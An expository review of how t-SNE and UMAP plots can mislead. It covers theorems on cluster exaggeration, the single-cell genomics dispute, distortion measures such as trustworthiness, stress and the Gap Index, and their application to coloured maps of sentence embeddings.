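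For each sentence, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours (15 by default) and ignores the rest. Let rᵢ be the distance from sentence i to its nearest neighbour. A neighbour at distance d gets the weight exp(−(d − rᵢ)/σᵢ), and UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. If j has the weight a as a neighbour of i, and i has the weight b as a neighbour of j, the edge between them has the weight a + b − ab, so two sentences are strongly connected even if only one of these weights is high.

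UMAP then arranges the points so that similarities on the plot match the edge weights. Neighbours attract each other and other pairs repel. Calculating the repulsion between all pairs would take too long, so each time the software pulls two neighbours together, it pushes away only a few randomly drawn points. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, discuss this shortcut, called negative sampling, and compare UMAP with t-SNE.

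| | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | perplexity | number of neighbours, k |
| Affinities of one sentence | fall with squared distance, add up to 1 | fall with distance beyond the nearest neighbour, add up to log₂ k |
| Similarity on the plot | 1/(1 + d²), divided by the total over all pairs | 1/(1 + αd^(2β)), not divided |
| Quantity reduced | Kullback–Leibler divergence | cross-entropy, summed over pairs |
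| Usual starting layout | random or PCA | computed from the neighbour graph |

A setting for how tightly points may pack determines the constants α and β. When both are 1, the formula is the same as t-SNE's before normalization.

### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, asked what a t-SNE plot proves about the data behind it. Most of their answer rests on one property of the affinities, which Lee and Verleysen had already described in 2011. Adding a constant C to every squared distance does not change them:

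exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

The factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term in its denominator, so it cancels. This holds for any σᵢ, so the entropy stays the same and a given perplexity leads to the same widths as before.

If a sentence has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, and σ is 1, the exponentials are 0.607 and 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives affinities of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding C = 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 104. Both exponentials are now tiny, but their ratio is still e^1.5, about 4.5, so the affinities do not change. The second neighbour was originally twice as far away as the first. After the shift it is only 1.5% farther, with the first at a distance of 10.05 and the second at 10.20.

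The same constant C can always be added to the squared distance between every pair of sentences if the space has enough dimensions. Each sentence gets an extra coordinate of its own, equal to √(C/2) for that sentence and 0 for all the others. Two sentences then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the affinities unchanged, because σᵢ scales with them.

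Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the dataset's score is the average over its points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that hardly differ. If typical squared distances were 1 within clusters and 4 between them, the score would be (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 before the shift and 0.015 after it.

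Their main theorem generalises this. For any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points, and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is the original's multiplied by that factor. t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both datasets at every perplexity. (A possible output is a layout in which the net force on every point is zero, so the algorithm would stop there.) A plot with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score of 0.01.

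They built such an "impostor" for a well-known set of measurements on 2,638 blood cells, each with 50 coordinates. They shrank all the squared distances until the largest equalled a small number ε, then added 1 to each, so every squared distance is between 1 and 1 + ε. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and the impostor are practically indistinguishable, although all the cells in the impostor are almost equally far apart. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both, but in different positions. UMAP subtracts each cell's distance to its nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to every distance would not change its graph, but the impostor adds the constant to the squared distances.

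### Small changes with large effects

A second theorem shows that t-SNE can be unstable. Any two plots that t-SNE can produce for n points can come from two datasets whose corresponding squared distances are arbitrarily close. The proof applies the impostor recipe to the data behind each plot, which makes the points in each dataset nearly equidistant, so the two datasets have nearly the same distances. To illustrate this, Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all exactly 1 apart and changed the distances by at most about 1%. Different changes gave very different plots, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same datasets.

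Adding a single point can also erase clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

This happens because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to every point than the points are to one another. If each of D coordinates has independent noise with variance s², a point's squared distance to the centre of its cloud is about Ds², but its squared distance to another point in the cloud is about 2Ds². If two clouds have centres g apart, the squared distance from a point in either cloud to the midpoint between them is about Ds² + g²/4, which is less than 2Ds² unless g is very large. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly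 all the others and takes up much of the affinity that had held each cluster together. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. One such point affected UMAP less, though several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

Bergam and colleagues also tried this on sentence embeddings, using RoBERTa vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, each an average of a cluster centre and some randomly chosen articles, halved the topics' silhouette score on the t-SNE plot. A corpus might contain similar points by accident, such as articles that mix several topics. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens, because its points were designed to disrupt the plot.

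By contrast, adding 1,100 points far away from all the articles did not degrade the topic clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the added points into the map. A third theorem explains part of this. It limits how extreme an outlier can look, measured as the width of the empty gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1 if the diameter is smaller). For large datasets, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on any t-SNE plot, whatever it is in the original data. In practice it was seldom above 0.2. Each sentence's affinities add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is very remote, so t-SNE always pulls it towards the others. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

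### What the theorems leave standing

The impostor data keep the rank order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbour as before, the same second nearest, and so on. Someone who uses the plot to see which cells are near each other would be right about both datasets, and a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest neighbours would do equally well on both. The mistake is to treat the white space between groups as a measure of how different they are.

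The shift can even be useful. Noise particular to each sentence, spread over many dimensions, acts much like the private coordinates in the construction above and adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. This amount doesn't affect t-SNE, which can therefore recover clusters that the noise obscures in the raw distances. The resulting plot exaggerates the clusters as a picture of the model's actual distances, but it helps a reader who is looking for groups underneath the noise.

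These are also worst cases, because someone chose the alterations to the 200 points to get a particular plot. Random alterations would usually give a shapeless cloud at ordinary perplexities. The theorems apply to t-SNE on the full vectors, but many authors first reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions with PCA, which can discard the added coordinates, and then the exact equality fails. In tests with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

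Earlier theorems show that strong clusters in the data lead to clusters on the plot. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE with early exaggeration recovers well-separated clusters, and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that round, well-separated clusters appear as distinct groups on the plot. These theorems don't contradict the later ones, because a plot can also show clusters when the data has no strong ones.

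A two-dimensional plot can also show only a limited number of separate clusters, whatever method produces it. Verma gives a counting argument for this in the lecture slides *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*. If clusters must stay at least a tenth of the plot's width apart, only about 100 fit, so if a corpus has more topics than that, some must be crowded together.

### Why sentence embeddings are vulnerable

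Random pairs of sentence embeddings are nearly the same distance apart, though their distances vary much more than those among the 200 points. For a bell-shaped cloud of vectors with participation ratio p, the standard deviation of the squared distances between random pairs is √(2/p) times their average. The embedding model BGE-base had a participation ratio of about 118, which gives a standard deviation of 13% of the average for squared distances and about 6.5% for the distances themselves.

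For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so t-SNE is also unaffected by adding a constant to all the cosines or multiplying them by a positive factor. Suppose one model gives sentences on the same topic a cosine of 0.60 and sentences on different topics 0.20, while a second model, whose vectors are closer together, gives 0.76 and 0.72. If every cosine in the second model is 0.7 plus a tenth of the cosine in the first, the two t-SNE maps can be identical, although the gap between same-topic and different-topic cosines is ten times as large in the first model. UMAP's graph is also identical if the user measures distance as 1 minus the cosine, a common choice for text. Automatic colour limits hide differences in scale in a similar way. Two such maps therefore cannot show which of two models or layers separates fair from unfair sentences more strongly.

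When distances are nearly equal, t-SNE can also hide a property that the vectors contain. Suppose each embedding has 118 independent coordinates with variance 1, plus one that is +1 for fair sentences and −1 for unfair ones. Without that last coordinate, the squared distances between embeddings average 236, with a standard deviation of about 31. A difference in fairness adds only 4 to the squared distance. Among the 2% of sentences closest to a given one, only about 60% would share its fairness, compared with 50% by chance. A map coloured by fairness would look mixed, so mixed colours are weak evidence that the model lacks the property, as with PCA.

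### Reading a coloured map

The white space between two clusters is a poor guide to how different they are, for the reasons Bergam and colleagues prove. Misreading this space can have consequences outside machine learning. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) describes criticism of a UMAP plot of genomes from a project to sequence a million American volunteers. Its points, coloured by self-reported race, formed seemingly well-defined clusters, which critics said falsely implied that race is biologically determined.

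The area of a cluster doesn't show how varied its sentences are. If distances within one group are ten times those within another and the two groups are far apart, the first group's σᵢ values will also be ten times as large. The affinities within the two groups will then be the same, and the clusters can have the same size and density on the plot. A tight cluster of fair sentences is therefore not evidence that their embeddings are closer together than those of unfair sentences.

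Distances between separate clusters are no more reliable. At a distance of 10σ, the exponential in t-SNE's affinity is e^(−50), and at 20σ it is e^(−200). Both are practically zero, so the attraction between the points is negligible in either case. The clusters' positions then depend mostly on repulsion and the starting layout. Starting from PCA can preserve some of the large-scale arrangement, but the PCA plot itself is better evidence for it.

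A colour gradient that runs across separate clusters is particularly easy to mistake for a fairness axis. Suppose there are three clusters, with low, middling and high average fairness. If they were placed in a row at random, the averages would run in order one time in three, since two of the six possible orders are monotonic. If they form a triangle, the averages always rise in order along some direction across the plot, so a reader who is free to choose the direction will always find a gradient.

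It is safer to ask whether neighbouring points share a colour, provided that the colours come from an independent source such as human ratings. A patch in which nearly all sentences have the same rating suggests that sentences close together in the full space tend to have similar ratings. An author can check this without the map by calculating what fraction of each sentence's 15 nearest neighbours in the full space have its label, and comparing this with the label's overall share. The fraction is the same for the blood cells and their impostor because it depends only on the order of the distances. It is also reasonable to hypothesise that a cluster exists if it reappears under different settings, starting layouts and samples of sentences. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical analysis of the algorithm, recommends confirming by experiment anything a UMAP plot suggests.

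### How common the unsafe readings are

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used projections to analyse data visually. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. They counted a use as misuse if the method does not aim to preserve the structure that the paper examined. They judged both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing the distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how far apart labelled classes are. They add that both methods show fairly well how much classes mix, but exaggerate the distance between them.

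Of the four common methods, UMAP had the highest rate of misuse and t-SNE had the most cases. The rate was also high for linear methods, at around 50% for both PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances. The pattern was similar among papers published after 2016 and after 2019, by which time widely read guides to t-SNE and UMAP had appeared.

These rates depend on judgements about what each paper was trying to do. Two people classified the papers, and their initial agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged each paper by its choice of method alone, because almost none reported the method's settings. Their verdict on outliers conflicts with the results of Bergam and colleagues. The verdict rests mainly on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, and it may hold for points at the edge of a cluster.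 For points far from everything else, the theorem and the fraud data are strong reasons not to rely on t-SNE.

About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, so Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these plots. Five said that colleagues had recommended t-SNE or UMAP, and one had used UMAP on an advisor's recommendation "without verification". Three chose UMAP because they expected reviewers to object to anything else, and two had asked ChatGPT. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four of the 12 did this without understanding what the settings do. If someone making a fairness map adjusts the perplexity until the colours separate, the separation is partly a result of those adjustments.

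The reviewed papers all come from visual analysis research, so the figures may not apply to work on language models. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) found that PCA was used much more often than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business.

### Running UMAP a thousand times

UMAP is partly random, so it can produce different plots of the same data even with the same settings. Nylund and colleagues measured this variation on 31 datasets, using the default settings. They ran UMAP 1,000 times on each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 times on those with up to 2 million, and 10 times on larger ones. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled each plot to fit the first as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference, called the Procrustes distance.

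The runs differed much more on some datasets than on others. On one made of circles in three dimensions, even the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could count different numbers of clusters. The point-by-point median of the aligned plots showed the true clusters.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real. When Nylund and colleagues gave UMAP a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, which has no clusters, the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to any one run. All of them showed the same denser and thinner areas, which came from chance variation in that sample of points. Repeating a run changes the algorithm's random choices but not the data.

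Running the projection several times, with slightly different data each time, tests whether a pattern is false. Nylund and colleagues added random noise or left out some of the points, then took the median of the resulting plots. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns with little effect on standard projection-quality scores. Larger amounts preserved the overall arrangement better but damaged the local neighbourhoods, which UMAP otherwise shows best. For a map of sentences, the simplest version is to leave out a random tenth of the sentences each time and check whether the same groups reappear.

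## The single-cell dispute and how distortion is measured

The most fully argued dispute about whether two-dimensional plots are evidence comes from single-cell genomics, where laboratories measure how active thousands of genes are in each of thousands of cells. Each cell becomes a vector with one coordinate per gene. Researchers usually reduce these vectors to a few dozen dimensions with PCA, then to two with t-SNE or UMAP, and colour each point by cell type. The result has the same form as a coloured map of sentences, and most of the arguments about it apply to sentence maps too.

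### Cells in the shape of an elephant

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that two dimensions are too few for single-cell data and that two-dimensional plots hinder exploration more than they help. They compared plots with the full gene measurements for several sets of mouse cells, including neurons and cells from whole embryos.

They first listed each cell's 30 nearest cells in the gene data and its 30 nearest on the plot. They then calculated the Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is 1 minus the number of shared cells divided by the number of distinct cells across both. For t-SNE and UMAP plots the average was consistently above 0.7. If two lists of 30 share m cells, the distance is 1 − m/(60 − m), so a value of 0.7 means that they share about 14 and that the plot has lost 54% of the neighbours, not 70%. Much of this loss came before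 the final step, because the 50-dimensional PCA vectors had similarly poor overlap with the gene data, especially in large datasets.

The plots also preserved relations between cell types poorly. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by their average distance from it, and the rankings on the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the gene data.

Distances were preserved worst. In one embryo dataset, Chari and Pachter found over 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which all the cells were about equally far apart. These distances were small in some groups and large in others, but the UMAP plot scattered both kinds of group in the same way. Within such groups, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew 4-fold to 200-fold.

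Some of this distortion is unavoidable. Suppose n points are all equally far apart in the full space, and let d and D be the smallest and largest distances between them on the plot. Circles of diameter d around the points don't overlap, and they all fit in a region of diameter D + d. Comparing areas gives n·d² ≤ (D + d)², so D/d is at least √n − 1. Any plot of 10,000 equidistant sentences must place some pair at least 99 times as far apart as another. Chari and Pachter calculate that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That is a worst-case figure, because points that lie on a plane need only two.

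Plots can also mislead a reader who compares two methods. Chari and Pachter used two methods to merge two sets of pancreas cells measured with different techniques. In the merged data, both methods mixed the two sets about equally well, but the UMAP plots showed good mixing for one method and clear separation for the other.

When points are coloured by cluster and each cluster forms its own island, the plot isn't independent evidence for the clusters, because common software passes the same graph of nearest neighbours to both the clustering algorithm and UMAP.

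Chari and Pachter made the elephant with Picasso, a neural network designed to fill a chosen outline with the cells while preserving the distances between them. They scored its elephants on three datasets using two correlations between the gene data and the plot. The inter-type correlation compares distances between cell types, and the intra-type correlation compares how spread out each type is. The elephants did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the inter-type correlation and better on the intra-type correlation.

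### Four measures of distortion

How much the elephant proves depends on what these scores measure. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) reviews existing measures and finds little agreement on how to evaluate a projection. The common measures compare either lists of neighbours or distances. Let δᵢⱼ be the distance between points i and j in the full space, and dᵢⱼ their distance on the plot. Let Aᵢ be the k nearest neighbours of point i in the full space, and Bᵢ its k nearest on the plot.

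**Neighbour recall** is the share of the original neighbours that are still neighbours on the plot, averaged over all N points:

Q(k) = (1/kN) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ|

*How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues, 2011) gives k/(N − 1) as the expected recall for a random layout of N points, where recall is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours that the layout preserves. If a plot of 1,000 sentences preserves 2 of a sentence's 10 nearest neighbours, recall for that sentence is 20%. That is poor preservation, but it is about 20 times better than the 10/999, or about 1%, expected by chance.

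Recall doesn't measure how far a neighbour moves in rank. Lueks and colleagues point out that a neighbour that slips from 10th place to 11th counts as lost, while one that slips from 1st to 10th does not. They propose a separate setting for how large a change in rank to tolerate. They also suggest colouring each point by its contribution to the score, to show where on the plot the errors are.

**Trustworthiness** penalises false neighbours by how far away they really are:

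T(k) = 1 − 2/(Nk(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

The inner sum covers the points j that are among the k nearest to i on the plot but not in the full space, and rᵢⱼ is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the full space. **Continuity** instead covers the points that are among the k nearest in the full space but not on the plot, and uses their ranks on the plot. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) stresses that trustworthiness matters most for small values of k, because readers rely on close neighbours to interpret a plot.

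In the example with 1,000 sentences, 8 of the 10 neighbours on the plot are false, so recall is 20%. Suppose this holds for every sentence, and that the false neighbours are on average 60th nearest in the full space. The inner sum for each sentence is then 8 × (60 − 10) = 400, and T = 1 − 2 × 400/(10 × 1,969), or about 0.96. A random layout has a trustworthiness of about 0.50, because nearly all its neighbours are false and their average rank is about 505. A reader who assumes that a useless plot scores 0 will therefore overrate every plot.

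**Correlation of distances** is the ordinary correlation between δᵢⱼ and dᵢⱼ over all pairs of points:

ρ = Σ(δᵢⱼ − δ̄)(dᵢⱼ − d̄) / √(Σ(δᵢⱼ − δ̄)² · Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)²)

Here δ̄ and d̄ are the average distances. A version called Shepard goodness uses the ranks of the distances instead of their values. Chari and Pachter's inter-type correlation applies the same idea to cell types.

**Stress** adds up the squared errors in the distances:

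σ = Σ(δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σδᵢⱼ²

A perfect plot has a stress of 0. Enlarging a plot changes its stress even though the picture stays the same, so the scale-normalised version first multiplies the plot's distances by the constant that makes σ smallest. The resulting stress is 1 − (Σδᵢⱼdᵢⱼ)²/(Σδᵢⱼ² · Σdᵢⱼ²).

A plot that ignores the data can still have a good stress score. If all the sentences are equally far apart in the full space, the formula reduces to 1 minus the ratio of the square of the average distance on the plot to the average squared distance on the plot. For points scattered at random over a disc of radius 1, the average distance is 0.905 and the average squared distance is 1, so the stress is about 0.18. Sentence embeddings are often close to this case, since the distances in BGE-base vary by only about 6.5%. An author who reports stress should therefore also report it for a random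 layout.

### The reply to the elephant

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the comparison and got the same result. On Chari and Pachter's two correlations, two-dimensional PCA did best, and the elephants matched or beat t-SNE and UMAP. But both correlations measure how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to do. Lause and colleagues therefore scored the same plots on neighbours and cell types.

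| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-dimensional PCA and elephants |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour accuracy (do neighbours on the plot have the same cell type?) | above 90% | below 62% |
| Neighbour recall, 10 neighbours | above 15%, below 40% | below 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP led by more than 0.3 on the silhouette score, which measures how compact and separate the cell types are. They also led by more than 0.25 on a measure of how well clusters found on the plot match the cell types. So an elephant-shaped plot is not always as faithful to the data as a t-SNE plot.

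A plot can have low recall and high accuracy if it replaces a cell's neighbours with other cells of the same type. Suppose a corpus has 500 fair sentences and 500 unfair ones, and the plot replaces all ten nearest neighbours of every fair sentence with other fair sentences. For the fair sentences, recall is then 0% and accuracy is 100%. The plot is useless for finding the sentences most similar to a given fair sentence, but its colours correctly show that fair sentences have fair neighbours.

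The silhouette result is weaker evidence for t-SNE and UMAP. Their plots scored much higher than the gene data itself, and Lause and colleagues conclude, perhaps rightly, that distances in so many dimensions are unreliable and may not be worth preserving. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can draw perfectly separated clusters from data with a silhouette score of almost zero, so a high score on the plot shows that the clusters are easy to see but doesn't show that the plot is faithful to the data.

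Another weakness is that the cell types came from clustering the same gene data, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating cells of known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types, while PCA did best on distances. The simulation shows that t-SNE and UMAP can reveal real groups, but it doesn't test how often they draw false ones, because all the simulated groups were real.

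The two papers also differ on whether the plots lose information about cell types. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbours, and the predictions were consistently less accurate in two dimensions than in more. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and partly different datasets, and found that predictions from t-SNE and UMAP were about as accurate as those from the full gene data, or more accurate. Neither paper tests whether the number of neighbours or the choice of data explains the difference.

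### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances, and neither recommends using positions on the plot for further calculations. They disagree about whether the plots are useful for exploring data. Chari and Pachter think that a reader can't tell real patterns from distortions without already knowing which patterns are real, and that adjusting the settings makes it easy to find what one expects. They prefer displays designed to answer one question, such as a heat map of the genes that define each cluster. Lause and colleagues recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, such as whether two groups are separate, as long as researchers then test them on the original data.

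Both sides can cite the same plot because they use different measures. In the example with a recall of 20%, a critic can say the plot loses 80% of each sentence's neighbours, while a defender can reply that it keeps 20 times as many as expected by chance and has a trustworthiness of 0.96. With 10,000 sentences, the recall expected by chance falls to 0.1%, so the same 20% recall is 200 times the chance level.

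The appropriate measure depends on what the author concludes from the plot. An author needs high recall to say that one particular sentence is among the nearest to another, and high neighbour accuracy with independent labels to say that fair sentences tend to have fair neighbours. The claim that fair and unfair sentences are far apart depends on distances, and Lause and colleagues' reply does not show that a t-SNE or UMAP plot is good evidence for that claim.

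### A continuum that UMAP divides

Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, takes a position between the two. He considers UMAP a powerful tool for exploration but thinks its plots confuse readers when authors present them as results.

His first example is 100 random points from one bell-shaped distribution in three dimensions, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of coordinates. These correlations put 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance along a single direction, so the cloud is cigar-shaped and has no separate groups. UMAP still splits it into pieces, and new random samples give different plots.

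Irizarry's second example uses genetic data from the HapMap3 project. He selected Puerto Ricans and African Americans, two populations with both European and West African ancestry, along with British, Spanish and Nigerian people to represent those ancestries. UMAP split the American populations into two distinct clusters, with some Puerto Ricans in the mostly African American cluster and some African Americans in the other. In the PCA plot, the British and Spanish people were at one end of the first axis and the Nigerians at the other. The American populations lay between them, with no clear gap.

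The PCA plot alone wouldn't prove that the populations form a continuum, since groups that overlap on two components can be separate on a third. History provides stronger evidence, because people in both populations have the two ancestries in varying proportions, which should produce a gradual range. PCA also has the advantage that each axis is a weighted sum of genetic variants, and a reader can look up the weights. For a fairness map, human ratings could serve the same purpose as the historical evidence. If people rate many sentences as somewhat fair, a plot with two separate islands probably exaggerates the division.

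### Testing single points against scrambled data

A score for a whole plot doesn't show which points are reliable. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) scores each cell separately and compares the scores with those from scrambled data.

1. Take the half of all cells that were nearest to the cell before the projection. List their distances from it on the plot, in their original order of closeness.
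2. Take the half that are nearest on the plot and list their distances on the plot from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists. This is the cell's reliability score.
4. Shuffle each gene's values among the cells, separately for each gene. Run the projection again and calculate the scores for the shuffled data.
5. Label a real cell dubious if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th.

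With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the plot, the score is 1 if they keep their original order. It is 0.8 if the second and third have swapped places, which makes the first list 1, 3, 2, 4.

Shuffling keeps each gene's range of values but destroys the relations between genes, so the scores on shuffled data show what the projection produces when no cell has meaningful neighbours. For sentence embeddings, the same test would shuffle each coordinate's values among the sentences.

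Xia and colleagues also used the method to choose settings for t-SNE and UMAP, searching for those that gave the fewest dubious cells. The table shows the results with the original studies' settings and with the new ones. The last column in each group shows the remaining cells, which have neither label.

| Dataset | Method | Original: dubious | Trustworthy | Neither | New: dubious | Trustworthy | Neither |
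|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra polyps | t-SNE | 4.8% | 92.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 0.4% |
| Immune cells from cancer therapy | t-SNE | 1.8% | 84.0% | 14.2% | 0.1% | 95.9% | 4.0% |
| Injured mouse lungs | UMAP | 3.1% | 50.7% | 46.2% | 2.0% | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Mouse bone marrow | UMAP | 1.1% | 98.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

In the Hydra data, the original plot split one type of neuron into two clusters that weren't next to each other, and one of them consisted of dubious cells. The two clusters had almost the same gene activity, and they merged when Xia and colleagues raised the perplexity from 40 to 230. The method had detected a false division that a reader could have taken for a discovery.

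The share of dubious cells makes the plots look better than they are, because a cell is dubious only if it scores worse than nearly all the shuffled ones. Cells without a label score in the ordinary range for shuffled data, so there is no good evidence that the plot is reliable for them either. In the lung data, 46% of the cells have no label and only 3% are dubious. Part of the improvement from the new settings is also to be expected, because Xia and colleagues chose the settings by the same count that they then report.

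### Measuring the empty space

Readers recognise clusters by the gaps between them, but recall, trustworthiness and stress compare only points. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) show in *Mind the Gaps* that these scores can fail to detect false gaps. They scattered 3,000 points at random over a nearly flat square, and t-SNE drew clusters with empty regions between them. The projection's trustworthiness was 0.9999 and its stress 0.0196, both close to perfect. Small movements of the points are enough to open a gap and hardly change which points are neighbours, so scores based on neighbours stay high.

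Their Warping Index divides the plot into triangles with points at the corners and no points inside, then compares each triangle's area with that of the triangle the same three points form in the full space. The index runs from 0 (no distortion) to 1. It was 0.001 for a PCA plot of the square and 0.776 for the t-SNE plot.

*Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) presents a revised version, the Gap Index. Let a be a triangle's share of the total area of the triangles on the plot, and b its share in the full space. The triangle's deformation is (a − b)/max(a, b), which is positive if the plot stretches it and negative if the plot compresses it. A triangle with 10% of the area on the plot but 2% in the full space has a deformation of 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. The Gap Index averages the absolute values of these deformations,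 giving more weight to triangles that are large in either space. A plot's author can also colour the triangles behind the points to show which gaps are false.

In another test, Ros and colleagues projected 5,000 random points from a 200-dimensional ball and then gradually moved the plotted points away from 50 randomly chosen ones, which opened visible holes. The Gap Index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, while the other measures hardly changed.

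The index may be less informative for sentence embeddings. Ros and colleagues warn that when distances in the full space are nearly equal, all the original triangles have similar areas, so the index mostly reflects the density of points on the plot. Every large gap would then count as stretched, even one between groups that really differ. An author could check for this by comparing the index with its value for shuffled embeddings.

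### Good scores for meaningless plots

In *Necessary but not Sufficient*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) tried to produce bad plots with good scores. They started from a normal projection and trained a neural network to predict a quality score for each point from its position. They then trained a second network to place the points where the predicted score was high. They did this 480 times, once for each combination of six datasets, four projection methods, five targets (each of four measures, and all four together) and four neighbourhood sizes, and calculated 17 measures each time.

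Many of the resulting plots had points squashed against the edges and no readable pattern, yet they scored about as well as the originals or better. For a set of handwritten digits projected with Isomap, an older non-linear method, trustworthiness rose from 0.763 to 0.910. Five rounds of a standard layout algorithm then spread the points into more plausible shapes, such as rings and dumbbells, that correspond to nothing in the data. This had little effect on the scores.

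Good scores were harder to fake on some measures. In an example from a slide presentation by Telea (2025), a fake plot of human activity data scored 0.98 for trustworthiness and 0.97 for continuity, compared with 0.99 for both in the original. But the Jaccard overlap between the lists of neighbours fell from 0.37 to 0.13. If every point had the average overlap, recall would have fallen from 54% to 23%. Correlation of distances also tended to drop when Machado and colleagues targeted the neighbour measures.

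The elephant is the reverse case, scoring well on distances and badly on neighbours, so reporting one measure of each kind makes it harder for a bad plot to pass. Machado and colleagues recommend neighbour overlap, correlation of distances and two label-based measures, but they found no single measure that always exposed a fake.

They conclude that good scores are necessary but not sufficient for a good plot. The claim that they are not sufficient is well supported, although the plots behind it are deliberate fakes, and they consider it unlikely that an ordinary projection would go wrong in this way. The claim that good scores are necessary needs a qualification, because only the scores relevant to the reader's conclusion have to be good. Lause and colleagues' PCA plots kept fewer than 5% of neighbours, but low recall doesn't invalidate a correlation between human ratings and the first component,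 such as the one for BERT's moral direction.

### Which sentences lose their neighbours

Neighbour recall works as well for text as for cells. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (October 2026), Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan measured how many of its ten nearest neighbours a word or sentence keeps when PCA reduces its vector to fewer dimensions. They used three sets of 200-dimensional word vectors and four sentence embedding models: MiniLM-L6 and GTE-small, with 384 dimensions, and MPNet-base and Nomic v1.5, with 768. They tested 872 sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and computed the PCA axes from 8,000 other sentences in it.

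MiniLM's average recall of nearest neighbours was 72% with 256 dimensions, 63% with 128, 51% with 64 and 38% with 32. Chance is about 1%. Nomic's recall was 53% with 256 dimensions and 42% with 64. Loganathan and colleagues didn't test two dimensions, but MiniLM's sentences had already lost most of their nearest neighbours at 32 dimensions, 16 times as many as a flat plot has.

Recall varied widely from one item to another. For the word vectors at 32 dimensions, the average was between 26% and 48%, depending on the set, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Two properties of the full vectors helped to predict which items would lose most:

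- **Retained energy** is the share of an item's squared length, after centring, that lies in the dimensions PCA keeps.
- **Neighbourhood contrast** is the item's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours minus its average similarity to the next twenty.

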